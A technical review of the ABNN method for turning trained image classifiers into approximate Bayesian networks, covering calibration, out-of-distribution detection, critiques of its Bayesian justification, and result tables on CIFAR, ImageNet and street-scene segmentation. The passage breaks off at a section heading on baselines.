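# ABNN: turning a trained vision network into an approximate Bayesian one (Franchi and co-authors, CVPR 2024)

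## What problem is ABNN meant to solve?

ABNN, short for Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network, is a method for better estimating when an image-recognition network may be wrong. It takes a trained network, adds random noise to some of its layers, briefly retrains a small part of the network, and averages several noisy predictions. *Make Me a BNN* introduced the method at CVPR 2024, one of the main computer-vision conferences, after a first version of the paper appeared in December 2023. The paper is by Gianni Franchi, Olivier Laurent and Maxence Leguéry of ENSTA Paris, a French engineering school, with Andrei Bursuc of valeo.ai, Andrea Pilzer of NVIDIA and Angela Yao of the National University of Singapore.

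Franchi and colleagues name autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and industrial visual inspection as settings where accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a network. In the slides for their CVPR talk, they add that users and decision-makers need to know how confident a prediction is, because errors in healthcare or autonomous systems can have severe consequences. The argument assumes that people or systems will act differently when confidence is low. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two examples, both of which require reliable confidence estimates: if a car's obstacle detector has low confidence, the car should rely more on its other sensors when braking, and if a diagnostic system has low confidence, it should hand the case to a doctor.

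### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers already output something that looks like confidence. The network computes one raw score $z_k$ for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People commonly read the largest of these numbers as the probability that the answer is right. The exponential makes this number sensitive to small differences in the raw scores. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Softmax also can't express "none of these", because it must divide all the probability among classes from the training set. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

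A classifier's confidence can be inaccurate even on ordinary images. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network of a 1990s design was roughly calibrated on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They attribute this to the training loss, which a network can still lower by raising its confidence once it classifies almost every training image correctly. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. But some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

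The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 images, and we sort them into two bins split at a confidence of 0.5. The lower bin holds 40 images with an average confidence of 0.40, and the network gets 18 of them right, for an accuracy of 0.45. The upper bin holds 60 images with an average confidence of 0.90, and the network gets 45 right, for an accuracy of 0.75. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11 on the percentage scale that the ABNN paper uses. The network is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident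 in the upper one, and these errors add up instead of cancelling because the formula takes absolute values.

A model can get a low ECE without learning to tell its inputs apart. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero. ECE also depends on the number of bins and uses only the top probability for each input, so two models that distribute the remaining probability very differently can get the same score.

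Temperature scaling is a much simpler remedy for miscalibration than ABNN. Guo and colleagues divided all the raw scores by one constant, fitted on held-out images, and this was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. It leaves the predicted class unchanged. Franchi and colleagues do not list it among their baselines, which is a pity, since anyone who only wants better calibration would try it first. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, which is not true in the noise experiment.

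### Telling familiar from unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike those the network was trained on. In the ABNN experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 have to distinguish images in those datasets from images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the unfamiliar images are textures.

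Franchi and colleagues use a very simple detector that scores each image by its maximum softmax probability and treats high-scoring images as familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that this score can be useful for ranking images even when it is misleading as a probability. In the experiment that gave noise to a digit classifier, real digits tended to score even higher than the noise, and the score separated the two groups fairly well.

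Three figures describe how good the separation is:

- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.
- AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. One group counts as "positive"; precision is the share of images labelled positive that really are, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector finds. Guessing gives roughly the proportion of positives in the test set, so AUPR values from different test sets are hard to compare.
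- FPR95 fixes the threshold at the point where 95% of the positives pass and reports how many negatives pass with them. Lower is better.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, and the familiar ones count as positives, as is the convention in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). If the threshold that accepts 950 familiar images also accepts 200 unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 20%. A system meant to hand unfamiliar cases to a person would fail to hand over those 200. Franchi and colleagues do not state which group they count as positive. The choice does not affect AUC, but it can change AUPR and FPR95.

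### The Bayesian answer, and its cost

A network can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training set. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trace this problem to the use of a single fitted function. Far from the training data, the function extrapolates, and softmax can turn a large extrapolated score into near certainty. Other functions that fit the same data might extrapolate quite differently, but ordinary training keeps only one.

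A Bayesian neural network (BNN) tries to take the others into account. It starts from a prior $P(\omega)$, a probability distribution over the network's weights $\omega$ before any data. Combining the prior with how well each setting of the weights explains the training data $D$ gives the posterior, the distribution over weights that remains plausible afterwards:

$$P(\omega \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \omega)\,P(\omega)$$

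Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights looks for a single peak of this distribution. A BNN averages the predictions of all possible weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \omega)\,P(\omega \mid D)\,d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a modern vision network. In practice one draws a limited number $K$ of weight settings and averages those:

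$$P(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y \mid x, \omega_k)$$

An illustration in the ABNN paper shows why averaging several models' predictions could help detect unfamiliar images. Three models classify an image from outside their training data. One predicts "cat", another "dog" and the third "apple", each with probability 0.9. If these are the only classes and each model splits its remaining 0.1 evenly, the average probability of each class is one third. The maximum softmax score drops from 0.9 to 0.33, low enough for a detector to flag the image. On a clear picture of a cat, all three models would predict "cat" and its average probability would stay high.

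Such disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. If a photograph is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, 50-50 may be a reasonable output for every model, and the average will also be 50-50.

A BNN therefore needs samples whose predictions disagree in the right places, and these are hard to get. The posterior of a modern network has millions of dimensions and many separate peaks, or modes. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled it as accurately as they could with a method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take the equivalent of tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Their BNNs beat ordinary training and detected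 unfamiliar inputs well, but were surprisingly bad at classifying familiar objects under changed conditions. This result shows that even a very good approximation to the posterior doesn't guarantee reliability.

The standard compromise is variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Each weight then has a mean and a standard deviation, and each training step draws its value at random from that Gaussian. Gal and Ghahramani say this doubles the number of parameters, while Franchi and colleagues say it triples them. The fitted distribution also typically covers only one mode of the posterior. The random draws add noise to the gradients, which are used to update the weights. In the supplement to their paper, Franchi and colleagues measured the variance of the gradients in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and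 found it was 1.8 times as high in the variational version as in the ordinary one.

The paper's variational network reached only 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.5% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 41% and 79%, and the variational network's calibration was worse on both datasets. Few people would give up twenty points of accuracy for an uncertainty estimate. A specialist might well do better, though, since these results come from the researchers' own implementation, which they found hard to train.

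### Cheaper substitutes

The most successful alternative drops the explicit posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks separately, each from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. They recommend using five networks. Izmailov and colleagues later found that deep ensembles came closer than standard variational inference to the predictions of the posterior they had carefully sampled. The drawback is that five networks require five training runs, and five computations for every new image.

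Much of Franchi's earlier research aims to reduce these computing demands. TRADI (2020) tracks the distribution of a network's weights, LP-BNN (2023) encodes a BNN's posterior more compactly, and Packed-Ensembles (2023), with Laurent as first author, seeks a more efficient kind of ensemble. Franchi also led the work on MUAD (2022), a driving benchmark with day and night scenes, in which some test images contain animals and other objects outside the ordinary classes. Bursuc co-authored all four papers. ABNN is also meant to be an approximation that needs little computation, but the paper criticizes many earlier methods, including TRADI and LP-BNN, for requiring particular network architectures and awkward trade-offs between computation, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimate. These limitations are an obstacle for someone who wants to keep an already trained network.

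Post-hoc methods avoid this obstacle by starting from a trained network. The main post-hoc alternatives to ABNN are Monte Carlo dropout, Monte Carlo batch normalization and the Laplace approximation.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step and is normally turned off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and average the results. They show that this amounts to a form of approximate Bayesian inference. It requires no retraining if the network was trained with dropout.

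Many vision networks have batch normalization instead, which standardises the signals in a layer. During training it uses the mean and spread of a small random batch of images, and afterwards it uses fixed values. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018) introduce Monte Carlo batch normalization (MCBN), which brings the randomness back at prediction time by drawing a fresh batch of training images for each pass. MCBN therefore requires the training images, and its randomness shrinks as the batch grows because the statistics of larger batches vary less. *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2020) reports that, for models trained on pictures of clothing, the measured uncertainty almost vanished with batches of 1,024 or more.

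The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there, so the weights can vary less where the loss rises steeply and more where it is flat. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Laplace Redux* that it performs about as well as other approximations, typically with much less computation. A common shortcut for large networks is to apply it only to the last layer, so that layer's weights are random and all earlier weights stay fixed.

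Franchi and colleagues object most specifically to last-layer methods, which work only with the high-level features that reach the end of the network. They hold that signs of a changed environment, or of a small anomaly in a street scene, lie mostly in the low-level features of earlier layers. If those layers map a strange object onto the same features as a car, randomness in the last layer cannot tell the two apart. The logic is sound, but how often this happens is an empirical question, and they rely on earlier detection methods that combine several layers rather than on a test of their own. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) cites contrary evidence that last-layer approximations perform competitively with those covering every layer.

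Researchers still have not settled on a post-hoc method. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) write that many strong methods need retraining, repeated sampling or computationally heavy curvature calculations, and may change the original network's predictions. Their method moves the uncertainty from the weights to the activations, the signals passing between layers, and leaves the original predictions unchanged. ABNN needs some retraining and sampling, and puts its noise in the normalization layers, which occur throughout most modern vision networks, including the early layers.

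## How does ABNN convert a trained network, and is the result Bayesian?

A normalization layer standardises its input with a mean $\hat{\mu}$ and a standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$, then multiplies each channel, or feature, by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Layer and instance normalization, unlike batch normalization, calculate the mean and standard deviation from a single image. ABNN works with all three types and adds noise to the scale.

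### The conversion

Franchi and colleagues convert a trained network in five steps:

1. Copy the trained network.
2. Replace every normalization layer with a Bayesian normalization layer (BNL), which keeps the old $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as starting values and multiplies the scale by random noise.
3. Fine-tune $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on the training images for a few epochs, or passes through the training set, and leave all other weights alone.
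4. Return to the original network and repeat, to get $M$ fine-tuned copies (typically three or four).
5. To classify an image, run it through each copy $L$ times with fresh noise, and average the $M \times L$ predictions.

On CIFAR, fine-tuning lasts five epochs and follows 200 epochs of ordinary training. In ResNet-50, it changes about 53,000 of the network's 23.5 million parameters. The main CIFAR results use $M = 3$ and $L = 3$, so each answer is an average of nine predictions.

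The new layer computes

$$\text{BNL}(h) = \frac{h - \hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}} \times \gamma\,(1 + \alpha\epsilon) + \beta, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where $h$ is the incoming signal and $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, separate for each channel. Suppose the standardised input is 1, with $\gamma = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The original layer outputs 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. With a noise draw of +1.2, the BNL outputs 0.8 × 1.12 + 0.1 = 0.996, and with a draw of −0.5 it outputs 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86. Over many draws the output averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

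The noise multiplier $\alpha$ appears only in the supplement, where Franchi and colleagues give it as 0.1 for CIFAR, 0.01 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.0004 for ViT, a vision transformer. They introduce it as an aid to stable and fast training, but accuracy can also depend on it. The formula in the main paper has no $\alpha$, which amounts to setting it to 1, so anyone who implements ABNN from the main paper alone will probably get a broken network. When Franchi and colleagues added noise of that size without any fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 19%, while noise of 0.1 left it at 95.5%.

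The noise also grows with the standardised input. An input of 3 gets three times as much noise as an input of 1, and an input of 0 gets none. This might help with unfamiliar images in networks with batch normalization, which uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training. A strange image could then produce unusually large standardised values, and the BNL would add the most noise to those. Franchi and colleagues do not test this.

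### The loss and the random prior

Each copy minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = -\sum_i (1 + \eta_{y_i}) \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \omega) - \log P(\omega)$$

over the training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$. With $\eta = 0$, the sum is ordinary cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. The last term is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The new part is $\eta$, which Franchi and colleagues call the random prior. Before fine-tuning a copy, they pick some classes at random and multiply the loss on those classes, by a factor of 5 or 7 according to the main paper. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for an ordinary class and 1.56 for a class with a factor of 7. Each copy therefore concentrates on different classes, which should stop them all from settling on the same solution.

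Calling $\eta$ a prior is misleading, because a prior describes which weights are plausible before any data, whereas $\eta$ changes how much the data count. Giving a class a factor of 7 has the same effect on the loss as including every image of that class seven times. Each copy of the network therefore fits a different version of the dataset, and even perfect training would find a peak of the posterior for that altered dataset.

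Random changes to training can produce genuine posterior samples in some cases. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows that this works for a linear model with Gaussian noise if one adds suitable noise to the training targets and pulls the weights towards a random draw from the prior. Franchi and colleagues have no comparable result for random class weights.

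What they offer is an argument in the supplement that assumes a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. The trained network sits at the bottom of the bowl, where the gradient of the ordinary loss is zero. The first step of fine-tuning therefore depends only on $\mathcal{E}$, the extra loss from the random prior:

$$\omega^{(1)} = \omega^{(0)} - \lambda \nabla \mathcal{E}(\omega^{(0)})$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. If $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are small enough, this step barely changes the total loss. Franchi and colleagues infer that the gradient barely changes either, so later steps continue in the same direction. Copies with different class weights would then move in different directions while their losses stayed similar.

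At most, this shows that the random prior can give the copies different weights without raising the loss much. It can't show that they reach different modes of the posterior, because a convex loss has only one valley. The argument also needs a small $\eta$, but a factor of 7 means that $\eta$ is 6. In addition, two points with similar losses can have very different gradients. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that the term is theoretically debatable for real networks, whose losses are not convex, and rely on experiments to justify it.

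### Do the copies reach different modes?

The paper's most direct evidence is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map. Franchi and colleagues trained three ABNN copies from one ResNet-50, along with a deep ensemble of three ResNet-50s, and plotted their raw class scores on 384 images as training went on. The ABNN copies' scores moved apart, though less than those of the ensemble members, and the researchers conclude that ABNN leaves its starting minimum and explores different modes.

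The t-SNE map may exaggerate the diversity of the method Franchi and co-authors recommend, because they trained all the parameters for this experiment, not only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. We also can't infer from a gap on the map whether a region of high loss separates two networks, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

A better test is to move in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and check whether accuracy drops along the way. If it doesn't, the two networks are in the same low-loss basin. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, ran this test on networks fine-tuned from a single checkpoint for a new task and found no significant drop. An ensemble of five such networks reached 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 86.8% for five that started from separately trained checkpoints. With the methods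 they tried, networks that left the basin were worse.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, which gives the copies more room to separate than ABNN's brief training of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ does. I suspect ABNN's copies usually share a basin too, though the random prior does push them apart. Franchi and colleagues do not report the straight-line test, which would take little compute.

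The copies could still be useful if they shared a basin. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that one basin of a convolutional network can contain an ensemble almost as good as a deep ensemble. But the researchers could build it only by training its members to imitate networks from other basins. Without that training, a significant gap remained.

### Does the noise represent a posterior?

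Scaling a channel up or down has nearly the same effect as scaling all the weights that feed into it. Each ABNN copy therefore defines a probability distribution over weights, and the method averages predictions over that distribution, as a BNN does. But for the distribution to approximate a posterior, the data should determine both its centre and its width.

In ABNN the data affect the centre of the distribution, through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but they don't determine its relative width. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation of every scale is 10% of its value, however tightly the training images constrain it. A posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, our uncertainty about its bias is about a tenth of what it was after 100. Osband and colleagues prove that dropout with a fixed rate lacks this property, since repeating the whole dataset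 many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They admit the example is somewhat contrived, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed $\alpha$.

The supplement has a section on whether ABNN is a BNN, but it only calculates the mean and variance of the BNL's output. Those follow from the BNL's formula whatever the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so we can't use them to judge whether the distribution resembles the posterior.

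ABNN's loss also differs from the usual objective of variational inference, which fits a distribution $q$ to the posterior by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log P(D \mid \omega)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q \,\|\, P\right)$$

The first term is larger when the weights explain the data better. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Without the second term, training would generally push the noise towards zero, since noise makes the training images harder to fit. ABNN has no such term, and only the fixed $\alpha$ keeps its noise from vanishing. Franchi and colleagues describe their objective as maximising the MAP (maximum a posteriori), which means searching for the single most probable setting of the weights.

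The best argument that ABNN is Bayesian starts from its CVPR slides, which compare the method to adding Gaussian dropout to the normalization layers and then fine-tuning. Gaussian dropout multiplies signals by random numbers centred on 1, instead of switching some of them off. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) showed that training with Gaussian dropout can be a form of variational inference even though its loss has no divergence term. They found that only the log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a weight's size, makes the divergence independent of the learned weights. Under that prior and with a fixed noise level, the divergence is constant, so leaving it out doesn't affect training.

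This resolves the complaint about the missing term, but not the one about the width. Kingma and colleagues also showed how to learn the noise level from the data by maximising the same objective, and in their experiments this worked at least as well as fixed noise. ABNN doesn't learn the noise level. It also uses weight decay and random class weights, which the log-uniform derivation doesn't include.

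A more basic objection to the defence is that the log-uniform prior generally leaves no valid posterior to approximate, as Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. The prior gives as much weight to the range from 0.01 to 0.1 as to the range from 0.001 to 0.01, and so on without end towards zero, so its total is infinite. The total usually stays infinite after multiplying by the likelihood, because the data usually still have some probability when one of the network's weights is zero. No rescaling can then turn the result into a probability distribution. Cutting off the extremes produces a proper prior, but the result can depend heavily on the cutoffs. Hron and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty estimates lack their usual Bayesian meaning, though the method may still work well as a kind of penalised maximum likelihood.

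One could avoid the log-uniform prior by treating only the noise as random and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as ordinary parameters. If the prior for the noise is the same Gaussian that ABNN samples from, the divergence is zero and the objective is valid, at least without the random class weights. But the data then have no effect on the noise distribution, which is the same after training as before.

In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) interpret dropout in a way that fits ABNN better. They treat the noise as part of the model and training as a MAP search for the remaining parameters, which matches how Franchi and colleagues describe their loss. They also argue that dropout mainly trains a network to work without noise. In one of their language models, the training loss fell steadily from 2.88 to 2.73 as they reduced the noise to zero at prediction time.

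ABNN's choice of layers and its use of several copies raise two further problems. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) avoids batch normalization in Bayesian experiments, partly because it makes the likelihood of one image depend on the others in its batch, and partly because the means and standard deviations must be recalculated for each sample of the weights. Franchi and colleagues describe no such recalculation. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues argue that the multiple peaks in the predictions of Monte Carlo dropout come from the method's design, not from the true posterior. ABNN is open to a similar criticism, since training three copies gives three clusters of weights whatever the posterior looks like.

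I would therefore call ABNN a small ensemble of fine-tuned networks with Gaussian dropout in their normalization layers. It uses the Bayesian averaging formula, but there is little reason to think that its samples follow the posterior. Its uncertainty estimates could still be good, since deep ensembles also have no explicit posterior and work well.

### Is ABNN easier to train than a BNN?

Franchi and colleagues argue that ABNN has more stable gradients than a variational BNN, where the gradient in one layer depends on the random weights in the next. In ABNN, the noise affects only the channels. They work through a network with two hidden layers and assume that the random quantities at each neuron are independent, that certain noise terms have equal variance in both methods, and that the weights are of similar size. Under these assumptions, the gradient varies least for $\beta$, more, and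 about equally, for $\gamma$ and the BNN's mean weights, and most for the BNN's standard deviations.

The measurements that showed the BNN's gradients to be noisier than the ordinary network's also cover ABNN (variances in units of $10^{-4}$):

| Network | Parameters measured | ResNet-50 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All weights except biases | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| Variational BNN | Mean weights | 2.54 | 2.53 |
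| ABNN | Parameters of the BNLs | 0.032 | 0.099 |

For ResNet-50, ABNN's figure is about 80 times lower than the BNN's, but it is also about 45 times lower than the ordinary network's. The ordinary network has no weight noise, so reduced noise can't be the main explanation. The three rows cover different sets of parameters, and Franchi and colleagues attribute ABNN's low figure to training only the BNLs. A fairer comparison would measure the gradients of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in all three networks. ABNN is still plausibly easier to train, since it starts from a working network and changes very little of it.

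### How much do the samples disagree?

One can measure disagreement between sampled models with mutual information, which is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid x, \omega_m)\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(P(y \mid x, \omega_m)\bigr)$$

Entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$, is zero for a completely certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the earlier example of the "cat", "dog" and "apple" models, the average prediction of one third for each class has an entropy of 1.10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Each model's prediction (0.9, 0.05 and 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39, so the mutual information is about 0.70. The mutual information would be zero if all three models made the same prediction.

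Franchi and colleagues report that ABNN's average disagreement is 0.000139 on familiar images and 0.000522 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.139 and 0.179 for the variational BNN. They emphasise that ABNN's disagreement is 3.76 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, while the BNN's is only 1.28 times as high. They take this as a sign that ABNN is better at detecting unfamiliar images.

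The ratio points in the right direction, but the amounts are tiny. ABNN's figure for unfamiliar images is less than a thousandth of the 0.70 in the example. With two classes and an average probability of 0.9, it would correspond to predictions that vary by about one percentage point. An average can hide a few images with strong disagreement, but ABNN's samples must agree almost completely on most images. The BNN is also a weak comparison, since some of its disagreement on familiar images may reflect poor training. It isn't clear which samples the figures compare, because the main paper refers to different ABNN checkpoints and the supplement refers to samples from a single ABNN.

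Franchi and colleagues found that changing $L$, the number of noise samples, made little difference, and they advise against large values. They suggest this is because fine-tuning with noise makes the network robust to it. The noise is also very weak. Under Kingma and colleagues' conversion, $\alpha = 0.1$ corresponds to a dropout rate of about 1%, and the 0.01 used for ResNet-50 on ImageNet to about 0.01%. Kingma and colleagues used rates of 20% and 50% in their own experiments with handwritten digits. Most of ABNN's diversity therefore probably comes from differences between the $M$ copies.

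## How much do calibration and out-of-distribution detection improve, and why?

ABNN's samples make nearly the same predictions, but the converted networks still do better than the originals on most of the paper's tests. Franchi and colleagues tested image classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, on street scenes. On CIFAR they used ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10, which has fewer but much wider layers.

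### Results on CIFAR

Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and FPR95 in percent. The ensembles have three members.

| Network and dataset | Single model | ABNN | MCBN | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 / 3.1 / 23.6 | 95.0 / 1.0 / 17.5 | 95.0 / 0.7 / 20.1 | 96.0 / 0.8 / 15.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 / 8.9 / 57.6 | 77.8 / 4.5 / 51.3 | 78.4 / 2.8 / 57.7 | 80.9 / 2.6 / 52.5 |
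| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 2.9 / 20.4 | 95.3 / 1.1 / 16.3 | 95.5 / 0.5 / 14.6 | 95.8 / 1.3 / 12.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 15.6 / 80.1 | 80.4 / 3.4 / 58.0 | 80.4 / 1.4 / 63.1 | 82.5 / 22.9 / 71.3 |

ABNN improves on the single model's ECE and FPR95 in all four settings and changes accuracy by at most half a point. MCBN, which needs no fine-tuning, has a lower ECE than ABNN in all four, but ABNN is better at detecting unfamiliar images in three. Monte Carlo dropout is also competitive with ABNN on WideResNet, with an ECE of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. On ResNet-50, however, its FPR95 is much worse than the single model's.

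FPR95 appears to treat the unfamiliar images as the positives, judging by a test in the supplement. When Franchi and colleagues added so much noise that the CIFAR-10 network was practically guessing, with an AUC of 51%, its AUPR was still 72%. Guessing would give that AUPR if the unfamiliar images were the positives, because SVHN's test set of about 26,000 images makes up 72% of the combined test set. If so, an FPR95 of 17.5 means that a detector that catches 95% of the SVHN house numbers also flags 17.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, this false-alarm rate is still 58% after conversion.

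### Results on ImageNet

The gains on ImageNet are smaller:

| Network | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Single model | 77.8 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 80.9 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ABNN | 79.5 | 9.65 | 17.8 | 82.0 | 65.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Deep ensemble | 79.2 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 83.4 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Laplace | 80.4 | 44.3 | 13.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 |
| ViT | Single model | 80.0 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 84.1 | 58.5 |
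| ViT | ABNN | 80.6 | 4.32 | 21.7 | 85.4 | 55.1 |
| ViT | Deep ensemble | 81.7 | 13.5 | 21.7 | 85.5 | 60.3 |
| ViT | Laplace | 81.0 | 10.8 | 22.1 | 83.1 | 70.6 |

The Laplace result for ResNet-50 is odd. The method centres a Gaussian on the trained weights, so it shouldn't change accuracy much. On CIFAR it changes accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, but here accuracy rises by 2.6 points. Overconfidence alone also can't explain the ECE of 44.3. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network with 80.4% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 19.6 points on average, and at least 24.7 points must come from underconfidence. A badly chosen Gaussian could make the network underconfident, but it would be unlikely to make it more accurate.

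A different starting network would explain the accuracy. Franchi and colleagues say they trained some classifiers from scratch and took others from torchvision, a library that supplies trained networks. It is unclear from their wording whether they divided the classifiers by dataset (CIFAR or ImageNet) or by architecture (ResNet-50 or ViT). In the supplement, they say that all the ImageNet models follow a training recipe called A3, but that it was not always feasible to follow it exactly.

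If the rows do start from different networks, ABNN's 1.7-point accuracy gain on ResNet-50 is also doubtful. Alternatively, ABNN's fine-tuning may have changed more of the network here. Franchi and colleagues specify in the December 2023 version that they fine-tuned only the normalization layers for the CIFAR table, so they may have trained other weights in the remaining experiments.

### Results on street scenes

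For segmentation, Franchi and colleagues used DeepLabv3+, built on ResNet-50, on three datasets. StreetHazards contains synthetic scenes, with 250 kinds of unfamiliar object in the test images. In BDD-Anomaly, the unfamiliar objects are motorcycles and trains. MUAD has 19 ordinary classes and three unfamiliar ones. The standard measure of segmentation quality is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

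| Dataset | Method | mIoU | ECE | AUPR | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | Single model | 53.90 | 6.52 | 6.91 | 86.60 | 35.74 |
| StreetHazards | ABNN | 53.82 | 6.09 | 7.85 | 88.39 | 32.02 |
| StreetHazards | Deep ensemble | 55.59 | 5.33 | 8.32 | 87.94 | 30.29 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Single model | 47.63 | 17.68 | 4.50 | 85.15 | 28.78 |
| BDD-Anomaly | ABNN | 48.76 | 14.03 | 5.98 | 85.74 | 29.01 |
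| BDD-Anomaly | Deep ensemble | 51.07 | 14.19 | 5.24 | 84.80 | 28.55 |
| MUAD | Single model | 57.32 | 6.07 | 26.04 | 86.24 | 39.43 |
| MUAD | ABNN | 61.96 | 5.58 | 24.37 | 91.55 | 21.68 |
| MUAD | Deep ensemble | 58.29 | 5.88 | 28.02 | 87.10 | 37.60 |

ABNN improves calibration on all three datasets, but its effect on detection is mixed. On BDD-Anomaly, AUPR improves but FPR95 gets slightly worse. On MUAD, FPR95 improves, falling by almost half, but AUPR gets worse. One metric can improve while the other worsens because AUPR depends heavily on the pixels ranked most suspicious, whereas FPR95 depends on how far down the ranking one must go to find nearly all the unfamiliar pixels. On MUAD, ABNN seems to make the difficult cases easier to find but also to put more false alarms near the top of the ranking.

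ABNN also raises mIoU on MUAD by 4.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the deep ensemble. That's a surprisingly large improvement for a method meant to preserve the original predictions. The six extra epochs of training might have helped the network even without the added noise.

### Two baselines for the same network

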